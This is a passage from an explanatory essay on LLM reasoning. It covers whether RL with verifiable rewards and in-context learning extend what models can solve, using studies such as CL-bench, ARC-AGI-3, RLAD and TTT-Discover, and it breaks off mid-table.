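| F, then 300 mixed examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

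After learning both operations separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved a single mixed problem in 64 attempts. RLVR then helped only Gemma. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RLVR. Those rare successes gave it something to learn from, even though it had solved none of the test problems.

The models could carry out each operation on its own but failed to connect the steps within one answer. A program that gave them one operation at a time and passed on the result should therefore have solved nearly every problem, so RLVR may not have been necessary here. Making more attempts did not help, at least up to 64.

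Models that had learned G only from mixed examples almost always failed when asked to perform it alone, even if they used it correctly in some longer solutions. Testing a skill in isolation can therefore make it look absent when the model can use it in another setting.

### A few worked examples from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to expand the range of real mathematics problems a model could solve. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved only rarely or not at all. They picked 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, trained the model on solutions written by a teacher model, and then trained it with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

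They tested five starting models on two years of AIME and the 500 MATH problems. With 256 attempts, the curriculum raised coverage by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed in 538 cases, counting each model and problem separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 cases they had previously solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

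Because the models also trained on a teacher's solutions, this isn't evidence about RLVR alone. The main comparison lacks a model trained on those solutions without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much each part contributed. A few dozen worked solutions are unlikely to have taught many new mathematical concepts. The teacher was instructed to use several approaches, reflect on its work and check the logic, so the models may mainly have learned better habits for using mathematics they already knew.

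The starting scores are a more serious problem. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of the MATH problems with one attempt in this study, whereas Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. A model that DeepSeek had specially trained to reason scored 15.2%. Such low scores suggest that many answers were cut off or in a form the checker didn't accept, and fixing that would raise coverage without adding mathematical ability. The count of 86 unsolved problems for another model also doesn't match its published scores, which imply 53. The study supports the idea of training on problems at the limit of what a model can solve, but its figures may overstate how far that limit moved.

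### What pre-training has to supply

In both Qu's experiments and the curriculum study, the models needed to solve at least a few problems before RLVR could help much. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical account of this starting point in *The Coverage Principle*. They compare the model with a reference that gives good answers. If π(y | x) is the reference's probability of giving answer y to problem x, and π̂(y | x) is the model's, their "coverage profile" is

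Cov_N = P( π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ),

where the answers are drawn from the reference. It measures the share of the reference's answers that the model makes at least N times rarer, so lower values are better, unlike coverage in the sense used so far. For example, suppose the reference gives a certain solution one time in ten and the model gives it one time in 100,000. The ratio is 10,000, so this solution counts against the model at N = 1,000 but not at N = 100,000.

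Chen and colleagues prove that a low coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for success when the model draws about N answers and a reliable checker picks the best. Pre-training is usually measured by how well the model predicts text on average, but this is a less reliable guide because the average can look good even when a few good answers have become extremely rare. In their experiments on a graph path-finding task, average prediction kept improving during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse, and the profile better predicted success with many attempts. The profile is hard to use on real models because nobody knows the reference's exact probabilities for ordinary text.

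Pre-training is therefore decisive for a search that relies on repeated sampling, but less so for RLVR. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for methods such as GRPO. The earlier word-problem experiments fit that view, since RLVR failed in a rare setting unless pre-training had included enough of it. In the Manufactoria experiment, however, no complete solutions had been observed from the model at the start, yet credit for partly working programs was enough for it to begin improving. Pre-training still had to supply the ability to write programs that passed some of the tests.

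## Can a frozen model learn a new concept from its context?

If a model didn't learn a concept in pre-training, someone can still explain it in the model's context. The model's weights stay fixed while it reads the explanation and writes notes on it, so this counts as test-time reasoning. If this works for a whole subject, the concepts stored in the weights don't set the limit on what more reasoning can add.

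In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in an online discussion that a frozen model couldn't learn a new concept from its context. In his thought experiment, developers train a model on text that contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), or anything that grew out of it. They then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and give it a scratchpad for notes. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions whose answers aren't in the books, and that it couldn't develop the subject any further. He thinks it would fail just as badly if the context also included the notes Arthur Cayley made in the 1800s while inventing the matrix.

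Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment. The models trained on old text are too weak to settle the question, and talkie's context window would hold only a few pages of a textbook. Filtering modern text is hard too, because linear algebra is used throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics, and removing all the text that uses it would weaken the model in other ways. An older, narrower suggestion was to remove angular momentum but keep what people have written about ordinary momentum and about rotation.

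Byrnes accepts that models can pick up information from their context, and he thinks future ones might match whatever a person could learn in about a minute. His claim is about the years of learning it takes for a 15-year-old to become an expert by 35.

### Fresh eyes at every token

The argument rests on how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates the internal values for every token, using the previous layer's values for that token and the tokens before it. Within one forward pass, no information flows from a higher layer back to a lower one.

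This matters when concepts build on each other. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero list of numbers v that multiplication by M only rescales, so Mv = λv for some number λ. To understand this definition, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. If the weights contain none of these ideas, the network has to build them from the textbook in successive layers. Suppose a question depends on ten new concepts, each building on the last, and each takes four layers to work out. The network then uses 40 layers before it can start on the question. A model trained on linear algebra can recognise the word "eigenvector" in its early layers and use the rest for the problem.

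The model computes each new token by starting again at the first layer with the same weights, so a longer chain of thought doesn't add layers. Byrnes says the model therefore reads the textbook "with fresh eyes" each time and can't understand it any better than before, and that the same is true of its own notes. He contrasts this with a student, whose brain changes as she reads. After some weeks, she begins to understand sentences that used to be gibberish to her. If she could send her notes back to herself before she started, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to do the learning.

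The software stores intermediate values for each token at each layer in a store called the KV cache, and new tokens read from it. The phrase "fresh eyes" isn't quite right, because the software doesn't reprocess the whole textbook for every token. The values stored for the textbook went through the layers only once, so the limit on depth still applies to them.

### Three replies

One commenter replied that writing tokens removes the limit. The model uses its top layer to choose each token, which then enters the bottom layer on the next pass, so later passes can start from a conclusion that took the whole stack to reach. With 80 layers and 1,000 written tokens, the longest chain of dependent operations grows from 80 layers to about 80,000. Another reader pointed out that little information gets through each time, because each pass ends in a single choice from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary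 of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most about 17 bits. The first commenter agreed but thought that might be enough.

Byrnes answered that a textbook already contains the helpful sentences a model might write to itself, so adding the model's notes just makes the textbook longer. He doubts that any textbook could explain eigenvectors in one forward pass to a model that has never encountered linear algebra.

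The same commenter also argued that the KV cache can do the job of updated weights. A simplified attention layer, the part of the network that reads earlier tokens, shows how. Each earlier token i stores a key k_i and a value v_i, both lists of numbers. A new token supplies a query q, and the layer returns

Σ v_i (k_i · q) = (Σ v_i k_iᵀ) q.

The sum in brackets is a matrix that depends only on the context, and it acts on q just as a weight matrix would. Real attention layers also rescale the products k_i · q, so the comparison is less exact for them.

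Such a layer can perform a step of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in training. Byrnes himself cites 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues on how models can imitate a few such steps in context. Suppose the context shows 1 becoming 2 and 2 becoming 4, and the model has to find the multiplier w. Starting from w = 0, each step adds 0.1 × Σ (y − wx)x, where x is the input and y the output. The estimate goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and the error halves each time. If each layer performs one step, ten layers bring w within 0.002 of the correct value, 2.

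Ten steps are enough for one multiplier, but Byrnes is thinking of learning that takes millions of steps, each building on the last. A model could write its current estimate of w into its notes and continue from there, so the number of layers wouldn't limit how many steps it could take. Doing the same with a billion numbers would take a lot of computation.

The third reply is that training can teach a model to explain things to itself. Reinforcement learning could reward the model for finding analogies that suit its early layers, writing several explanations of the same idea, and switching to another when one isn't helping. The commenter conceded that today's models are bad at this and that pre-training may not build the necessary machinery. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human discovery of linear algebra. By the end of the exchange, the commenter still thought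 a near-future model could plausibly do this, but was a little less convinced.

Another participant, who mostly sided with Byrnes, imagined a network whose first layer could receive the final layer's output from the previous token. Its weights would still not have been trained on the new concepts, but that might not matter if the weights held only a general method of learning and the activations, the network's changing internal values, held what it had learned. Byrnes thinks such a network could exist in principle but that training would never produce a practical version.

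### What a chain of thought makes possible

A forward pass through a fixed number of layers can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Suppose a text describes a series of shuffles of five cups in a row. Computer scientists have proved that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer of fixed depth can find the final order in a single pass for lists of every length. A transformer that writes down the order after each shuffle can do it easily, because each new order depends only on the previous one and the next shuffle.

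William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal generalised this in 2023, showing that if the number of written tokens may grow as a polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof uses an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the input's length. Roughly, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that changes one symbol at a time. It writes out each change and looks back through the text to find the latest symbol at any position.

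These results show that a fixed number of layers doesn't make long serial computation impossible. Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. He says a language model could emulate a Turing machine through its context window without understanding what the machine was doing, but he considers this possibility irrelevant to what will happen in practice.

The time required supports him, at least for direct simulation. Suppose a model imitated a learning network with a billion weights by writing out every weight after each update. Even at one token per weight and 100 tokens a second, one update would take about 116 days, and a million updates would take over 300,000 years. A faster method may exist, but the theorems don't provide one.

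They also don't show that training would find the weights they describe. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, which the model can do well by storing common concepts in its weights, without acquiring a general method for learning new ones. Reinforcement learning could reward such a method directly, but only once some attempts succeed, as with RLVR in general. Easier exercises could provide the first successes, which would help if success on shallow concepts carries over to deeper ones. Byrnes adds that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms cover a space of only about 100 bits, far too few to describe a complete algorithm.

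Much of the disagreement is therefore about efficiency. Both sides accept that unlimited writing makes enormous computations possible, and both think present models are poor at learning deep subjects this way. But Byrnes also says it is impossible for any text to explain eigenvectors within one forward pass. This is a strong claim because it covers every text anyone could write, and he supports it mainly by pointing to the number of serial steps involved.

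A chain of thought may not need that kind of text. Suppose M has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and v = (1, 1). A model that can do only arithmetic could follow a written rule for multiplying them. It would calculate 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for the first row and 3 for the second, find that (3, 3) is 3 × (1, 1), and conclude that v is an eigenvector with λ = 3. Each token requires only one small step, so no single pass has to contain the whole idea.

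Byrnes's argument is stronger when the model has to decide what to try next. A proof may depend on noticing that a problem about populations or springs is really about eigenvectors, and the model won't find that in any written rule. It could expand every definition into arithmetic, but if each concept is defined by three simpler ones, expanding ten levels of definitions produces 59,049 elementary pieces. A skilled mathematician treats the top-level concept as a single thing. We don't yet know whether notes can give a fixed model something like that skill, or only a slow way of following instructions.

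Byrnes points to some indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pre-training data, and some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. He also thinks models do worse in large, idiosyncratic codebases. All of this fits his view, but we would also expect it if models learned from context slowly or weren't used to taking good notes.

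### Learning a rule and applying it many times

Cellular automata provide a cleaner test, because researchers can generate as many unfamiliar rules as they like. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible neighbourhoods, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Given a few successive rows, a model has to work out the hidden rule and predict later rows.

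*Beyond Memorization* (ICLR 2026) describes models trained on such sequences and tested on rules that never appeared in training. Most types of network inferred the new rule and predicted the next row accurately, but their performance dropped sharply when they had to predict several steps ahead. Adding layers was crucial, and recurrence (passing results through the same layers again), memory and extra test-time computation also helped, but the gains were limited. When the task was written as a game in ordinary language, current language models largely failed at the complex setting.

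A model with fixed weights can therefore learn a rule from context, and the number of serial steps is a bottleneck. This supports Byrnes's point about depth and the reply's point about extra computation. It is weaker evidence about linear algebra, because the networks had already learned the general form of the rules by training on many of the same kind and only had to identify which one applied.

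### From a grammar book to invented legal systems

An early test of learning from a book used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues asked models to translate it using a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. The models did worse than a person who had learned from the same materials, although Google reported the next year that Gemini 1.5 had reached a similar level to the person. Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit came from the book's translated examples, and very little from its explanations of grammar. A model given a textbook can therefore get better at a task without having understood the textbook's explanations.

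*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that covers many subjects. Experts wrote 500 contexts, such as the laws of a fictional country, the syntax of an invented programming language or the manual for a new product. They made up the material, altered real facts or used obscure and recent sources, then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on the contexts. When the researchers withheld the contexts, the solving rate fell below 1%, so prior knowledge alone is almost no help.

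Given the contexts, ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7% at high reasoning effort, only 2.5 percentage points more than at low effort. In several subject areas, GPT-5.2 gained nothing from higher effort or got worse. Every model that Dou and colleagues compared on inputs of different lengths did worse as the input grew.

The models solved the fewest tasks, 11.8% on average, when they had to find patterns in data or work inside a simulated environment instead of applying rules stated in the context. Dou and colleagues conclude that induction is harder than deduction. But GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, which is better than its overall score, and only 16.8% of those based on observational data, so induction alone doesn't explain the low average. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks closest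 to Byrnes's example, which involve unfamiliar mathematical systems.

These scores support Byrnes less strongly than they seem to, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement. Tasks have about 17 yes-or-no requirements on average. A model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would complete only about 43% of the tasks.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, examined which requirements GPT-5.1 missed. The model met 76% of all requirements but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. It missed exactly one requirement on 281 tasks, and in three quarters of these, that requirement was a local rule about the form or procedure of the answer. In one illustration, a model has to find anomalies in a log and write a particular warning label if an event number is missing. A model that finds the gap but omits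 the label fails the task. *ContextGuard* (2026) likewise describes answers that follow the right line of reasoning but fail because they miss a few scattered requirements.

Almost all of these local rules appear somewhere in the context, but only 23% can be inferred from the question itself. Zhong and colleagues therefore had the model first list every rule its answer had to follow. It then wrote a draft, checked it against the list and fixed any violations, without seeing the official requirements. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists taken from the wrong task lowered scores below the starting point, and a general round of criticism with the same amount of computation didn't improve them. The best of twelve existing methods for retrieving information, restructuring the context or checking answers had improved the score by less than one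 point.

Well-organised notes can therefore help a fixed model where more computation of a general kind doesn't. But here the notes mostly helped the model attend to rules it could already understand. Dou and colleagues similarly say that the knowledge in *CL-bench* is new but the model brings its own reasoning abilities. For example, a fictional legal system has new statutes and precedents, but the model already knows what statutes and precedents are. So neither high nor low scores on the benchmark would settle whether Byrnes is right.

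### Training a model to read

The third reply in the debate was that training could make models better at learning from context. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team tried this with 3,515 public documents. They changed the names and numbers in each document so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and had another model write questions about it. A stronger teacher model answered each question with and without the document. The team kept a question only if the teacher met at least 60% of the requirements with the document, at most 30% without it, and the gap between the two was at least 40 percentage points.

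They trained a model with 35 billion weights on about 9,600 examples of the teacher's reasoning and answers. Its score on *CL-bench* rose from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the much larger teacher's 23.9%. Reinforcement learning without the teacher's examples reached only 16.9%. The best model in the team's comparison, which didn't include the most advanced systems from OpenAI or Anthropic, scored 27.6%.

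The model's scores on general knowledge tests hardly changed, its score on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, fell slightly, and its scores on some reasoning tests rose. So the training seems to have improved its use of documents rather than simply adding facts to the weights. This is the best evidence here for the third reply, but it has the same weakness as the benchmark. The documents covered 16 of the benchmark's 18 subject areas, and the training questions came with similar lists of requirements, so the model may mainly have learned to follow local rules more carefully. The experiment doesn't show that the model can now learn a series of unfamiliar concepts that build on one another.

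### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the model no textbook to learn from. It is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 environments, while every leading model scored below 1%.

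The benchmark rewards efficient play. At launch, the score for each level was

(human actions / model's actions)²,

capped at 1, with the second-best of ten first-time players as the human standard. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for the level. Thinking between actions costs nothing, so a model can reason for as long as it likes but can't make up for bad ideas by trying every move.

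Scores rose quickly within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on 3 September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, using ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that runs the model and decides what goes into its context at each turn. The Standard harness lets the model select notes to carry forward. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which keeps the state of the model's reasoning between turns. With that harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

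Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, emphasizes the second harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch. Elias Mercer of EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two headline scores at the end of October. Mercer also notes that the 62.7% came at maximum reasoning effort, so a low effort setting can't explain the difference.

Both scores came from the same model, so the gap between them measures how much the handling of context can affect the score when the weights stay fixed. The scoring formula makes it hard to tell what the model did worse under the weaker setup, though. A model could score about 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the human standard, or by playing most levels perfectly and failing the others.

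OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes software that kept the model's reasoning from turn to turn and summarised the conversation when it grew too long. OpenAI says the model then needed less thought per move, because it didn't have to work out the game again each time, and learned better as play went on.

This is relevant to Byrnes's remark about fresh eyes, although the cases differ. A harness that discards reasoning makes the model start again at every turn, while Byrnes says the model starts again at every token even if the harness keeps everything. The saved reasoning was very useful, but if Byrnes were right about all new material, it should have been nearly useless, since the same fixed weights had to read it. He could reply that the model understood its notes because they described the game in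 familiar terms.

### How new are the rules of a new game?

Astra's notes suggest that he would have a point. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces ARC Prize's description of them. In one game, the model used a shorthand to record the level, the direction a hub was facing and the lengths of several mechanisms, and it linked each operation to the control that performed it. The arrangement and the shorthand were new, but orientation and length are old ideas.

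The human results support the same conclusion. People solved these games on their first encounter. Byrnes says people usually need much longer than a minute to build and absorb new concepts, and he suggests weeks or months for linear algebra. If an untrained player can discover a game's rules in one sitting, the rules probably don't require many new concepts that build on one another.

An older discussion compares two concepts a model might have to learn. A model could probably infer from two lists of objects that everything in the first is red and smaller than a microwave oven. Even if it had never met that category, it would only need to combine colour and size. Learning angular momentum without ever having read about it would be a more serious test. The rules in ARC-AGI-3 are far harder to find than the rule for the red objects, and finding them in so few actions is a real achievement,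 but they seem closer to that rule than to angular momentum.

The games still show that a fixed model can learn from its own experiments in an unfamiliar environment and use what it finds many turns later. A few months earlier, models could hardly do this. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 97.1% on one familiar environment with a hand-designed harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's notes, by contrast, had to work on new games. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the result impressive and says the main question is how robust the ability is. ARC Prize says that these are closed environments and that a near-perfect score doesn't prove general intelligence.

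### Notes in place of new weights

Some people think notes will be enough for most practical purposes, even if Byrnes is right about whole new subjects. In one proposal, a model ends each task by writing short memories that stay in its context and longer documents it can look up later. If a task needs half of a million-token context window, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens, would fill that space in 50 days. A newer model could then compress the notes and continue.

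Writing such notes is hard because the model has to judge what a fresh copy of itself would need but wouldn't know. Developers could train this skill by giving the notes to a fresh copy and rewarding the model for how well the copy performs, with a penalty for length. The tests would have to include unrelated tasks, so that the model also learns when to ignore its memories. Under this proposal, the notes would give the model the right information, and improving its general capability would be left to the next round of training.

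Byrnes thinks that making this separation concedes the main point. He imagines someone from 30,000 BC with a database of 1,000 modern textbooks and instructions to invent a cheaper lidar, a device that measures distance with lasers. The person could look up a limit on the energy of a laser pulse but wouldn't know what a laser was, and would need years of study before the database became useful. Today's models are better placed because they have already learned about lasers, but Byrnes says they would have the same trouble using a database from a science that doesn't exist yet.

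Measurements over longer periods show large early gains that then slow down. For *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance Seed let five models work on 134 tasks for 12 hours, with the chance to learn from the results of their actions. The average score closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time in hours, S_max is the level the curve approaches and t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there. The exponent β determines how sharply the curve bends. For Claude Opus 4.8, S_max was 0.55, t_mid was 0.8 hours and β was 0.93. The formula gives a score of 0.30 after one hour and 0.51 after twelve, and predicts only 0.53 after twenty-four.

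The apparent ceiling, S_max, is a fitted value and is less certain than the curve itself. GLM 5.1 had the highest S_max of the five models, at 0.63, but its curve rises so slowly that it reaches only 0.38 after twelve hours. About 40% of the predicted maximum therefore lies beyond the measured period. As with the charts of accuracy against compute, we can't tell from the shape of an average whether a model could still produce useful ideas on any one task.

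A direct test of Byrnes's prediction would compare two copies of a model that had never seen linear algebra. One would keep its weights fixed and work from textbooks and notes, and the other would train on the same books. If the fixed copy kept improving on problems that the books don't solve, without needing an impractical amount of compute, Byrnes would be wrong about what context can do. If it levelled off while the trained copy kept improving, the result would support his prediction much more strongly than any current benchmark does.

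## Should the search run over answers, plans or abstractions?

Suppose a solution needs four ideas, and a model has a 5% chance of producing each one. A complete solution succeeds about once in 160,000 tries (0.05⁴). If something can check each idea on its own, as in the earlier ten-step example, the model needs 20 tries per idea on average, or about 80 in total. The same model needs far fewer tries because it searches over single ideas instead of complete solutions.

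The example generously assumes that someone can divide the problem into four parts before anyone has solved it, that the chance of finding one idea doesn't depend on which others the model already has, and that the checker can recognise a right idea while the other three are missing. This last condition is often impossible to meet in mathematics, because a proof checker can confirm that a lemma is true but not that the final proof will need it. If a checker can only judge the ideas in pairs, each pair takes 400 tries, and the total rises from 80 to 800.

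Most systems can't check an idea directly, so they write it down, write solutions that use it and check those solutions. Writing down the idea first can still help if it makes the model try more kinds of ideas.

### Plans in words

Ordinary repeated sampling searches over complete answers. The model generates each answer independently, but usually follows the same plan. Suppose that plan never works for a given problem, and only one answer in a thousand uses a better plan, which works half the time. A hundred answers then have a 4.9% chance of including a correct one. Now suppose the model first lists ten different plans, and half of its lists include the better one. If it writes ten answers for each plan, it again produces a hundred answers, but the chance that at least one is correct is about 50%.

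The gain comes from the variety of plans in the list. If the model drew its ten plans independently, and each still had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the good one, writing ten answers per plan would lower the chance of success to about 1%, because the hundred answers would test only ten plans.

*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) argues that repeated sampling is inefficient because models keep producing very similar wrong programs. It therefore introduces PlanSearch, in which the model first writes a varied set of observations about a programming problem, then builds plans from them, and only then writes code.

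On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems chosen to exclude any that models saw in training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with PlanSearch solved 77.0% of the problems within 200 attempts. Ordinary repeated sampling reached 60.6% with 200 attempts, and the best score with one attempt was 41.4%. Comparing by number of attempts somewhat favors PlanSearch, because it also uses compute to write observations and plans. Across all the models and search methods in the study, the diversity of the generated ideas accurately predicted how much search would help. The models tested are now old, but this relationship may also hold for newer ones.

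### Abstractions as hints

Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RLAD*, trained models to search over abstractions, which are short descriptions of a technique, a useful fact or a common mistake. Like a hint in an exam, an abstraction can lead to many different solutions.

One of their examples is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The number 2025 is 3⁴ × 5² and has 15 divisors. The abstraction suggests writing each divisor as a pair of exponents. A set then qualifies if at least one member contains 3⁴ and at least one contains 5², so all that remains is to count such sets. Of the 32,768 possible sets, 4,096 have no member with 3⁴, 1,024 have none with 5² and 256 have neither, so 32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904 sets qualify.

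RLAD trains one model to write abstractions, which serve as hints, and another to solve problems with them. The abstraction writer's reward is the solver's success rate when using its abstractions. The solver earns a reward for correct answers only when it has an abstraction to work from, which discourages it from ignoring the abstractions. Another model checks that the abstractions don't reveal the answer. Before this training, the abstraction writer learned from examples written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini.

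The table shows accuracy on the 2025 AIME. DAPO is a form of RLVR without abstractions.

| Solver | No abstraction | Average over four abstractions | Best of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.8% | 36.3% | 40.0% |
| After DAPO | 37.9% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| After RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% | 48.3% |

The last column shows results for the best abstraction, which can only be identified in hindsight. The DAPO model did worse with hints than without them, and the untrained model scored eight points lower with them on an easier competition, so some models need training to use hints. Qu and colleagues report an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME, but going from 37.9% to 42.5% is a relative gain of only 12%.

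With more computation, a system can write more abstractions or more solutions for each one. The model should retry the same abstraction if its approach is right but it makes small slips, and switch to a new one if it keeps choosing a wrong approach. Qu and colleagues found that writing extra abstractions helped more as the budget grew. With 16 abstractions and 16 solutions for each, the RLAD model's pass@256 was 71%, compared with 65% for the DAPO model with 256 solutions written without abstractions. That is a difference of about two problems, since a year's AIME has only 30. RLAD also led by 87% to 82% with 65,536 solutions per problem, but this is weak evidence about reasoning, since that many random guesses would almost certainly include every possible AIME answer.

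These comparisons involve two differently trained solvers. Another test used o4-mini as the solver and kept its weights fixed. Hints from RLAD's much weaker abstraction writer raised o4-mini's success rate from 80.4% to 85.8% with one attempt, and from 84.8% to 90.0% with four. The test doesn't show that o4-mini could have found equally good hints by itself.

### Building on earlier programs

Evolutionary program search starts each attempt from an earlier solution. The software keeps an archive of programs and their scores. At each step it picks a program from the archive, usually one with a high score, and puts it in the model's context with feedback on earlier attempts. The model, whose weights stay fixed, writes a changed version, which the software runs, scores and adds to the archive.

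Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve made this method well known. OpenEvolve is an open version of AlphaEvolve. According to *AdaEvolve* (2026), ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples by choosing parents more carefully. *AdaEvolve* adjusts how intensively it searches as progress speeds up or slows down.

In the four-ideas example, the score can partly replace the checker. If each idea improves the score by itself, the archive keeps it while the model looks for the next one, and the search needs something closer to 80 tries than 160,000. If the score doesn't improve until all four ideas are in place, the archive doesn't help. The method is therefore better suited to problems where solutions can be better or worse, such as making a program faster, than to proofs that are simply right or wrong.

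A problem about inequalities shows what the model searches over. Take a function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. Its autoconvolution is

(f ∗ f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx.

Mathematicians want the largest constant C₁ for which the peak of f ∗ f is always at least C₁ times (∫ f)². Any function f gives an upper bound on C₁. For example, if f equals 1 on the whole interval, then ∫ f = 1/2 and the peak is 1/2, so C₁ can't exceed (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. The best bound found by people was 1.50973, and a later version of AlphaEvolve lowered it to 1.50317.

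In these searches, the model writes a program that looks for the thousands of numbers describing a good f, so it doesn't have to write them down itself. In one recent system, the program may run for ten minutes. Each sample from the model therefore starts its own numerical search, using a method the model chose. Letting the model write such a program can matter more than how the system picks parents. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that on mathematical bounds, simple and complicated search methods performed about equally well when they had the same search space, and that expanding the space improved all of them.

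### Training on the problem itself

*HarnessTTT* (2026) distinguishes discovery systems that change the model's weights from those that freeze the model and revise something outside it, such as a program, a prompt or the surrounding software. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) argues for changing the weights, comparing a frozen model to a student who can keep guessing but can never absorb the new ideas behind an assignment.

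Their method, TTT-Discover, applies reinforcement learning to a single problem while the search is running. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best solution counts. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[e^(βR)],

where R is the reward of an attempt and E is the average over attempts. A larger β puts more weight on the highest rewards. Suppose one approach always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 once in ten tries and otherwise 0. The safe approach has the higher average. With β = 10, though, the average of e^(βR) is about 148 for the safe approach and 2,204 for the risky one, so training favours the risky one. The method also keeps an archive. It picks parents by the best result that has come from each one so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

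A run makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 25,600 in all, at a cost of about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers compared this with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model. On one task, writing a fast program for a graphics processor, they also removed parts of the method:

| Method | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 5,352 |
| Archive and training with the special objective | 1,203 |
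| Training with the special objective, no archive | 5,274 |
| Archive, no training | 2,061 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Starting from an archive of earlier programs brought most of the improvement, and training without the archive brought almost none. But the search beat the best human program only when it combined training with the archive. Each figure comes from the best program in a run, so luck may explain part of the differences.

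### Notes against weight updates

The frozen model in that comparison had earlier programs to work from, but no organised record of lessons from the search. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added one. It kept TTT-Discover's archive and parent selection but replaced the weight updates with two sets of notes, both written by the same fixed model.

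One set contains practical lessons about writing programs that run correctly, and the other contains strategies. Whenever a change improves on the parent program, the model describes the idea behind it and groups similar ideas from different parts of the search. It then picks strategies that might help a new parent and writes instructions for applying them. The model writes half of the new programs with such instructions and half without.

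The table compares methods that all use gpt-oss-120b, on C₁ and two other open problems. The second autocorrelation inequality concerns a different ratio, and a higher bound is better. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the goal is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that no difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs too often. For 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} work well because the four differences, −2, −1, 1 and 2, each occur once. The bound is on how often the most frequent difference occurs, as a share of n, when n is very large.

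| Method | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | C₁ (lower is better) | Second inequality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,600 independent attempts | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve, fixed weights | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover's archive, fixed weights | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
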